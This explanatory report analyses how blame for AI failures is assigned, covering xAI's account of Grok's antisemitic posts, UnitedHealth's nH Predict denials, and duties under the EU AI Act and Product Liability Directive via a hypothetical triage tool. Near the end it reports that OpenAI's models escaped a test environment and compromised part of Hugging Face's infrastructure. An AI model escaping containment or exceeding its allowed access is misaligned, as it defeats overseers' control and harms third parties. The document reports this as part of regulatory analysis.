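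Others offered different explanations. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A group of mostly Democratic members of Congress asked whether the posts reflected biases in Grok's "training data and model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training). In a reply obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the underlying model had not caused it, and that no change to the model or its training data had been involved.

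xAI offered better evidence than Amazon did, because an ablation is a form of but-for test. If its engineers ran the tests well, Grok would probably not have posted as it did without those instructions. But the tests don't clear the model. A model that stayed the same can still be a cause, just as oxygen is a cause of a fire, and the same three instructions might not have led a differently trained model to praise Hitler. xAI could check this by giving them to other companies' models in the same conversations.

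The word "bug" may also make the instructions sound more accidental than they were. Czopek reports that xAI had deliberately updated Grok's public prompt a few days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That resembles the first of the three instructions. xAI could be right that an update activated old code by mistake and still have wanted a chatbot that was more likely to offend.

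xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, published the new prompt and added tests before release. All of this fits its account, and the tests could catch offensive behaviour whatever produced it. If the model was also a cause, though, another prompt could bring out the same behaviour. When users found that the newer Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, xAI changed the prompt but added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder (2025) reported. For that fault, at least, the company accepted that better instructions were not enough.

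The May fixes did not prevent the July failure, perhaps partly because of the explanation behind them. Extra review of employees' edits protects against a rogue employee, but the old instructions came back through an ordinary software update. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked which checks xAI had put in place after May. Senator Jacky Rosen later said that xAI had answered none of the questions in a bipartisan letter she led, according to her office. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether xAI never introduced the checks or the checks missed the update.

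### Did nH Predict decide anything?

In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the families blame the nH Predict algorithm for denials of care, while the company attributes them to its human reviewers. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Killoran and Park recount the families' allegation that UnitedHealth kept using the algorithm because the company expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal.

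The families' most quoted number, an alleged 90% error rate, comes from the share of appealed denials that patients got reversed. If UnitedHealth denied care to 10,000 people and 100 appealed, 90 successful appeals would be weak evidence about the other 9,900 denials. Some of those patients may have had weaker cases, and others may have been too ill to appeal.

UnitedHealth's account could be literally true and still misleading. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. A reviewer who follows such a target decides very little, even when signing every denial, and would score close to zero on Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility. But if reviewers often departed from the predictions, the company is right on the main point, and replacing the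 algorithm might not change many decisions.

UnitedHealth does not appear to have announced a fix, which is consistent with its position that the tool was not making the decisions. In 2024 it renamed naviHealth, the subsidiary that developed nH Predict, but that doesn't change how reviewers use a prediction. If the families are right, the company would need to drop the target, drop the tool, or give reviewers the time and authority to disagree with the tool's predictions.

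In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case was still ongoing in late September, when Potter (2026) reviewed it in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The most useful evidence would be records that pair each predicted length of stay with the reviewer's decision and the patient's medical notes. These records would show how often reviewers approved more days than the algorithm predicted, and whether they approved extra days for the patients who needed them.

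## What must providers and deployers do under the EU AI Act?

The UnitedHealth dispute depends on records that only the company holds. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this kind of problem in advance by dividing duties between providers and deployers, requiring both to keep logs, and making the provider investigate serious failures. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027 or later.

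The duties cover "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications, scoring credit and triaging emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Many medical devices need this assessment, so the triage tool would probably be high-risk on both grounds.

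The provider of an Annex III system can exempt it from high-risk classification by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. A triage company could probably not justify this exemption with UnitedHealth's argument that people make the decisions and the tool only guides them. An Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and scoring how urgently someone needs a doctor looks like profiling. The test for exemption appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the 2026 changes marked.

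### What the provider must do

Under Article 9, the triage company must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must design out each risk as far as technically feasible, control what it cannot remove, and give the hospital information and, where appropriate, training. A company that responded to every missed heart attack by sending nurses a reminder would be starting with the last of these measures instead of the first. But the duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

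Article 10 requires the data used for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The new Article 4a partly addresses Sara Hooker's objection that developers often don't know which records belong to which group. It lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when other data is not enough.

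The company must write instructions that state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. The instructions must also state how well it performs for specific groups, but only "when appropriate" (Article 13). Under Article 14, the company must design the system so that staff can understand its limits, interpret its scores, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A nurse who is aware of this tendency but still follows every score is not exercising independent judgment.

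After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs. If the company has reason to think the tool breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool and tell its customers (Article 20). If the tool endangers people, the company must investigate the causes, together with the hospital if the hospital reported the problem.

A provider must keep technical documents for ten years, but it has to keep the logs under its control for only six months unless the tool's purpose or another law calls for longer. Six months could be too short for a lawsuit. The families suing UnitedHealth waited more than two years for an order requiring the company to hand over documents.

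### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The hospital must use the tool as instructed and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may matter as much as training, because a nurse couldn't provide real oversight if her managers expected her to stick closely to the tool's scores, as UnitedHealth's managers reportedly did with nH Predict.

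If the hospital controls the data that goes into the tool, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to believe the tool could endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell patients it uses the tool, which might help a patient notice that her wait was determined by a score rather than by a doctor.

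Some deployers must also assess how an Annex III system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it (Article 27). The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A public hospital would have to describe which groups the tool could affect, what harm each might suffer, how staff would oversee the tool and what the hospital would do if harm occurred. A careful assessment could lead the hospital to question a threshold of 70. But the hospital would rely on the company's information about risks, so if the company never tested women separately, the hospital might not know what to ask.

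The nurse has no duties of her own under the Act, because a deployer is whoever uses a system "under its authority", and she works under the hospital's. A regulator that found poor oversight would therefore hold the hospital responsible, since it trained and equipped her, regardless of what newspapers wrote about her.

### Which causes do the duties reach?

Each of the five things that went wrong in the triage case relates to at least one of the Act's duties, but none of these duties would guarantee a fix.

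| What went wrong | Duty that bears on it | Where the duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a heart attack a score of 55 | Provider: an "appropriate level" of accuracy (Article 15) | An accurate tool can still misjudge some patients |
| The training data held few women with these symptoms | Provider: sufficiently representative data (Article 10) | The Act sets no figure for "sufficiently" |
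| Testing never looked at women separately | Provider: examine the data for bias and test against measures chosen in advance (Articles 9 and 10) | No article expressly requires separate results for women |
| The alert threshold stood at 70 | Hospital: follow the instructions (Article 26) | The instructions may leave the threshold to the hospital |
| Nobody overrode the score | Provider: make overriding possible (Article 14). Hospital: assign competent, supported staff (Article 26) | The nurse can still make a mistake |

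The Act is weakest on the choice of threshold. If the company's instructions recommend 50 and the hospital chooses 70, the hospital has broken a clear rule. If the instructions only explain how to change the setting, both could comply with the letter of the Act while the tool keeps missing patients. A regulator could still argue that the company should have foreseen the risk and given better advice, because Article 9 expects providers to reduce risk partly by supplying technical information.

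Neither set of duties fully covers a clerk who mistypes a patient's symptoms. Article 26 requires the hospital's data to be relevant and representative but does not mention accuracy. The company must make the tool as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise when people use it. It could add a check that flags implausible entries, but the check would miss typing errors that look plausible.

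Other causes fall outside these duties. The woman waited four hours, and with more doctors on shift she might have been seen within an hour, whatever her score. The company cannot hire doctors for its customers, and the hospital's duty to support the people who oversee the tool does not require it to staff the whole department. An inspector who checked only compliance with the AI Act could therefore find every document in order and miss the best fix.

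### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a hospital can acquire the provider's duties. It can put its own name on a high-risk system. It can make a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Or it can use an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to triage patients would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to test, document and monitor it.

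This rule could affect which fix a hospital chooses. Lowering the threshold would probably not make the hospital a provider if the company designed the threshold to be adjustable, but retraining the model on the hospital's own records of women might well make it one. A hospital with excellent records might therefore prefer to train its nurses, even if the data was the bigger problem. It could still have the model retrained without becoming a provider by giving the records to the company, if privacy law allowed this and the company was willing to do the retraining.

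When the role of provider passes to someone else, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also allow fines for companies that refuse.

However, a company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot maker prohibits this in its terms and a hospital does it anyway, the hospital takes on the duties of a provider but may have little of the information it needs to fulfil them. If a patient were then harmed, the hospital would struggle to find out why.

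The rule for physical products is different. A manufacturer that sells a device under its own name generally counts as the provider of any high-risk AI safety component inside it, even if another company wrote the software. This gives the authorities one company to approach, but that company may have to ask its supplier what went wrong.

### What the makers of general-purpose models owe

Many companies build their products on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and usually come from a few large developers. Suppose the triage company used such a model, and the model began giving women lower scores after an update. As the provider of the triage tool, the company would have to deal with the failure, but it might be unable to inspect the model.

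Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the triage company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how the requirement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its maker. Even with an agreement, the triage company could rerun the failure only if the agreement gave it access to the earlier version of the model.

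Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Most open models are exempt from this duty. Article 55 also requires makers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

These companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code asks them to decide who inside the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that these arrangements work. A company that has done this will find it harder to blame a failure on one engineer, because it will already have named the people responsible for preventing it.

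### Reporting a serious incident

A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the procedure for high-risk systems. If the triage tool were not a medical device, the steps after the heart attack would be as follows.

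1. The hospital immediately tells the company, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. This duty comes from Article 26.
2. The company reports to the authority in the country where the injury occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that the tool caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date is 15 days after the company or, where applicable, the hospital learned of the incident. This falls to 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. The first report may be incomplete.
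3. The company investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. Before it alters the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, it must inform the authorities.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. National authorities also notify the European Commission.

If the hospital cannot reach the provider, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties. Some companies report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for certain models and systems. The AI Office then passes the information to a national authority.

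But the triage tool is probably a medical device, in which case Article 73 requires a report only if the failure broke EU law protecting fundamental rights. Harm to one patient would go through the separate reporting system for medical devices. A pattern of low scores for women might count as discrimination, which the Commission's draft guidance treats as reportable when it significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. Whether a company reports the failure under the AI Act could therefore depend on whether it sees the low score as an isolated case or traces it to the training data.

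### What counts as a cause?

The Act does not define the causal link that a provider must look for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* proposes a but-for test of whether the same harm would have happened without the incident. A probable link is enough, and the cause can be indirect. In one example of an indirect cause, very close to the triage case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

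This test is sensible for reporting because it does not require anyone to choose a main cause. The company could not decline to report just because the nurse might have overridden the score.

The next paragraph of the draft partly undoes this. It limits causation to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A company could cite this passage and say that the nurse should have looked at the patient. The better reading is that relying too much on a score is an expected error, since Article 14 names automation bias. But the company would be the first to choose which reading to follow.

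Medical device law covers user mistakes more broadly. Its definition of an incident, which the draft quotes, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. If the screen showed the number 55 in large type and hid the symptoms in a menu, the nurse's mistake would be evidence about the product.

The but-for test can also miss a cause when another fault would have produced the same harm by itself, a weakness that Halpern's work addresses. If the clerk's typing error alone would have produced a low score, the company could argue that its model had not caused a serious incident. The model's flaw could still injure the next woman, even if the clerk types her symptoms correctly. The company would still have to correct a tool that breaks the Act's rules, but the authority might not hear about the flaw until someone else was hurt.

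The draft is dated 26 September 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 August. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft is unfinished. After the rule on medical devices, the words "For example" are followed only by empty brackets.

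### When the provider gives the first account

It makes sense to ask the provider to investigate first because it usually has the material needed for the stronger tests of causation. An authority starting from nothing could take months to learn as much.

The provider also has the most to lose from some of the answers. The company's explanation of the woman's injury could determine whether it has to recall its product, and a court might later use the same explanation to decide who pays compensation. Amazon's account of the Kiro outage shows how a company can describe one cause accurately and still rule out another too quickly. The triage company could do the same by truthfully reporting that the hospital had set the threshold too high.

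Timing strengthens the provider's position. The authority has seven days to respond, and a proper investigation of a model could easily take longer, so the authority's first measures may rest on the provider's initial report, which can be incomplete. If the provider blames the threshold in that report, the authority might warn other hospitals about their settings and leave the model in use. The warning might help patients, since the threshold was also a but-for cause, but it would be a mistake to close the case at that point.

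An earlier risk is that nobody files a report at all. The 15-day limit starts when someone becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event counts as one only if the AI system contributed to the harm. A company that sincerely believes the nurse caused the injury may conclude that it has nothing to report. The hospital's separate duty to notify the authorities makes the event less likely to escape scrutiny. However, the hospital may also prefer to blame only the nurse, because the true account could include its own threshold and training.

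The Act contains several protections against a self-serving account of a failure. The company and the hospital each keep the logs they control, so if both have copies, neither can easily change the record of what happened. The authority can demand the company's logs and documents. The duty to inform the authorities before altering the tool should also help preserve evidence. Under the draft guidance, alterations include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files.

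A company can follow this last rule without leaving a dangerous system running. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI had good reason to remove the offending instructions quickly. Under Article 73, a company in that position with a high-risk system could tell the authorities, save a copy of the old version and then make the change. Others could later use the copy to test whether the instructions alone had caused the behaviour. But the rule only requires the company to notify the authorities, so an authority that wanted a copy would have to ask for it before the old version was lost.

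The public may see little of what providers report. Authorities must keep this information confidential, and Article 73 does not require anyone to publish an incident report. A company could therefore give an authority a careful account of several causes but blame only one of them in its press release. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it could also leave the press release as the public account for years.

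Independent investigators examine plane crashes, but the Act creates no equivalent for AI accidents. Authorities can investigate, but the Act lets them decide how thoroughly. A useful minimum would be to ask the provider which other causes it considered, what tests it ran to rule them out, and whether the hospital agrees.

### What applies now

The new dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Legislators explained in its recitals that they pushed the dates back mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies.

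| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those makers, and Article 73 |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
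| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

The triage tool could belong to both of the last two groups, and the article that sets the dates does not specify which date would then apply. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's duties to limit for products whose own safety laws already protect people at least as well. It could therefore limit some of the duties in the triage table before they apply to a medical device.

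High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a private hospital bought the triage tool in 2026, the company might never have to meet the new data requirements as long as it left the design alone. This gives the company a reason to avoid a major redesign, even though the tool could need one. A company that wants to sell to public hospitals has less reason to put one off.

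The European Union's *Article 73* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the article's reporting duty begins to apply, and the amendments did not postpone it. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see who could be required to report an incident involving a high-risk system before then. A company may still choose to report one.

The duty to promote AI literacy already applies, so the hospital should be helping its nurses understand the triage tool. The amendments weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by running a decent training course, which is also the fix it might choose if it blamed the nurse.

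Enforcement is furthest along for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models itself and ask for changes or a recall. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models matters most for finding the causes of failures, because the regulator no longer has to rely on a provider's claim that its model behaved properly.

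The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of providers of most systems built on one of these models by the company that developed it, and of providers of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok, which xAI builds on its own model and offers on X, appears to qualify on both grounds. National authorities would still supervise a triage tool that is a medical device, unless it were part of such a platform.

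For the products it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep documents, explain its system and give access to it. It can also inspect offices, question staff and appoint independent experts. To make a company comply, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover, and it must publish its decisions. With these powers, it could test xAI's claim that old instructions, not the underlying model, caused a set of posts. The detailed procedure was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

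Makers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission's reporting form makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report before they are sure of the cause.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

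## Who pays under the revised EU Product Liability Directive?

A fine under the AI Act would not compensate the woman whose heart attack the triage tool missed. She would have to sue for compensation, and the EU has made it easier to sue over defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

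Liability under the Directive is strict, so the patient has to prove only that the software company's product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own software. The Directive settles the question by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. A provider under the AI Act counts as the software's manufacturer, as does a company that has someone else develop the software or that sells it under its own name.

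The maker of a defective component can also be liable. If the triage company built its tool on a general-purpose model, and a defect in the model made the tool defective, the patient could also claim against the model's supplier. The Directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside any business. If the company had built its tool on such a model, the company alone would be liable for the model's defects.

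If the manufacturer is outside the EU, patients can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable only if no such company can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. The test for "substantial" comes from product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and raises the risk or changes the hazard.

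### Which harms count

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. Several of the failures in the experiments and lawsuits described earlier would not be covered.

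| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart damage after a low triage score | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes for good | Yes | Private data |
| A neighbour's business records that an AI agent deletes | No | Data used for work |
| Money that an AI system steals from bank accounts | No | Purely financial loss |
| A loan that a bank refuses because the applicant is a woman | No | Discrimination |

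ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses. The Directive would not cover these financial losses, but the customers might have a claim against the agent's seller under contract law or other national rules, which the Directive does not affect.

These limits affect which failures a company has most reason to fix. If the triage tool makes women wait longer than men and one woman suffers heart damage, the company may owe her compensation. It owes nothing under the Directive to the women who waited too long but came to no harm, even though the same flaw delayed them all.

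### Proving a defect

The patient must prove her damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. Her medical records should establish the damage. Proving a defect is harder, because no triage tool catches every heart attack.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the needs of the people it is meant for. If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so also counts. A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. The Directive does not specify whether to compare the triage tool with its competitors or with a nurse working alone, and the outcome of a case could well depend on which comparison the court uses.

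A pattern of low scores for women would therefore be much stronger evidence of a defect than one low score, which would be weak evidence by itself. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about pacemakers in 2015. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the court held that a device from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that it was faulty itself.

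Under the directive, warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. Its recitals count some misuse as foreseeable use, such as mistakes people make when their concentration lapses. The company could not rely on a notice that the score is "for guidance only" if it should have expected busy nurses to follow the score anyway.

### Getting the evidence

The company holds most of the evidence about the model. If the patient requests evidence and has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose what is relevant. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. The company can request evidence from the patient in the same way.

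A court may also make the company compile documents from material it already has. If the company had tested the tool on 10,000 patients but reported only its overall accuracy, the court could ask for the results for women. The recitals do not clearly allow a court to order a new test, so the patient might still need an expert to show what a model trained on better records would have done.

EU member states differ on what courts can order companies to disclose. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a running comparison by lawyers at Covington (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025), reports that Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents. Under Finland's draft, courts can only order how a company presents existing evidence.

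### When the court fills the gaps

Even with the company's documents, the patient may not be able to show how millions of numbers in a model produced a score of 55. The Directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The tool was defective |
| The tool breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The tool was defective |
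| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The tool was defective |
| The tool was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The patient would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she would not have to explain how the model works or why that makes the cause hard to trace. She would then need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused her injury. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that a corrected model still scores her record below 70.

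Selling a tool without the logging that the law requires could count as breaking a safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet, so the patient would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

A presumption lets a court decide who loses when nobody can establish the facts. That may be fair, but it does not establish what caused the failure. If the company lost because it withheld its test results, the judgment would not help engineers choose between new training data and a new threshold. A newspaper that reported such a judgment as proof of a biased model could be misattributing the failure, even though the court had applied the law correctly.

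### What the company can say in its defence

The company escapes liability if it proves one of several defences. The traditional one is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Because a company can keep changing software for years, it cannot use this defence for a defect that comes from the software itself, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the triage tool safe, as long as the tool remains within its control. The tool is within the company's control if the company can send it updates.

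If an update in March lowered women's scores, the company would be liable for the resulting injuries even if the tool had been safe in January. It would also be liable if the tool developed a fault by continuing to learn. If the company offered a safety update and the hospital never installed it, the company would have a good defence against a claim that it had failed to supply one. That defence would be much weaker if the model had already been defective when it was sold.

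A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so the defence fails if the company never tested the tool on women separately but an ordinary test would have exposed the defect. The defence might succeed if no method or data available anywhere could have revealed it. Finland's draft law excludes this defence, while Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several other countries keep it.

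The model's supplier has a further defence if the fault lies in the triage company's design or in the instructions the company gave the supplier. If the supplier sold a sound general-purpose model and the triage company used a faulty formula to convert the model's output into scores, the tool would be defective, but only the triage company would be liable.

### The triage case at €100,000

Suppose the patient loses €100,000 in earnings and treatment costs, and a court finds that the triage tool was defective and caused the loss. She can claim the full amount from the company. If a defect in the model made the tool defective, the company and the model's supplier are jointly and severally liable, so she can claim from either or both, but can collect no more than €100,000 in total.

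| What the court finds | Most she can get from the company | Most she can get from the supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is defective, but the model is not | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| A defect in the model made the tool defective | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| The model was defective, and the patient was 10% at fault | €90,000 | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| The model was defective, and the hospital was careless | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
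| Nothing was defective, and only the hospital was careless | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The patient might be 10% at fault if, for example, she ignored a nurse's request to report worsening pain. The €90,000 figure applies if the court reduces her compensation in proportion to her fault. The Directive allows but does not require a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault, and it does not give a formula.

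If a product defect and a hospital's carelessness together cause a patient €100,000 in damage, the manufacturer is liable for the full amount. Under Article 13 of the Directive, someone else's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for damage that a defect helped cause. The European Parliament and Council justify the rule as consumer protection. It leaves the manufacturer, rather than the patient, to pursue the hospital.

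Suppose a patient is owed €100,000 and a court would assign 40% of the responsibility to the hospital, 35% to the company and 25% to the supplier. Under the baseline American rules in the mock-juror study, each would pay only its own share, so the company would owe €35,000. Under the Directive, the patient can collect the full €100,000 from the company, which must then try to recover €40,000 from the hospital and €25,000 from the supplier.

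### When the hospital pays

The patient could also sue the hospital, usually under national negligence or medical contract law, which the Directive leaves in place and which differs between countries. She would typically have to show, without the help of the Directive's presumptions, that the hospital fell below the proper standard of care, perhaps by choosing a threshold of 70 without checking how many heart attacks it would miss.

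Merely using an AI tool does not make an organisation its manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser remains liable under the existing rules for mistakes in the letters, but in his view she has not put a product on the market.

A hospital that develops its own triage tool counts as a manufacturer under the Directive, because the definition includes those who make a product for their own use. A public hospital that charges nothing would probably still count as one, since the recitals include products made for publicly funded services.

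The hospital could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a tool it had bought. Moving an adjustable threshold from 70 to 50 would be unlikely to count as a substantial modification if the company had foreseen such changes. Retraining the model on the hospital's own records could well count, as it could under the AI Act, and the hospital would then be strictly liable for any defect the retraining introduced. It would have a defence if the defect lay in a part it had not modified, such as the software that sounds the alert.

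### Where fault comes back

Under strict liability, the company owes the same amount for a defective tool even if newspapers and a judge blame the nurse who used it. This prevents the form of blame leakage in which blame for the AI moves to the user and the company pays less. Blame can still leak to the victim, however, because her own fault can reduce her compensation.

The parties can also argue about fault when the court decides whether a product is defective. Suppose the company's instructions recommended a threshold of 50 and the hospital set it to 95. The company would argue that its tool was safe when used properly. The patient would reply that the company should have foreseen such settings and blocked them. The court would have to judge the hospital's behaviour to decide whether the tool was defective, and it would apply the rule that the hospital's error doesn't matter only after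 finding a defect.

Causation raises a similar problem. If a clerk's typing error alone would have produced the low score, the company could argue that its defect made no difference. The Directive does not define the causal link, so national courts would have to decide how to treat two causes that were each enough to produce the score.

Fault matters again once the patient has been paid. The triage company's claims against the supplier and the hospital depend on national law, and each party has a reason to blame the others. The supplier may also have a contract in which the triage company agrees not to seek repayment, which is allowed if the supplier was a small company when it first sold the model. In the example above, the triage company would then bear €60,000 even after recovering the hospital's share. Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in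 Germany's case because ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements.

The public account of a failure may matter most before anyone sues. A patient who has heard only that a nurse made a mistake might accept a settlement from the hospital and never ask about the software. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But her right to compensation ordinarily ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Strict liability gives the software's maker little reason to improve it if injured patients don't suspect that it was at fault.

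Two other provisions should make fixes and accurate accounts somewhat more likely. Releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, and a recall creates no presumption of a defect, although a court can take the recall into account. The company can therefore repair the model without conceding the case. Countries must also publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts. These could correct mistaken press reports, but a case settled privately would produce no judgment to publish.

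### Twenty-seven national laws

Each EU government must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

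Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website.

If the patient lives in a country that misses the deadline, she cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private company. A court would apply the existing national law, reading it in line with the Directive as far as possible, so she could still face the old argument about whether software is a product.

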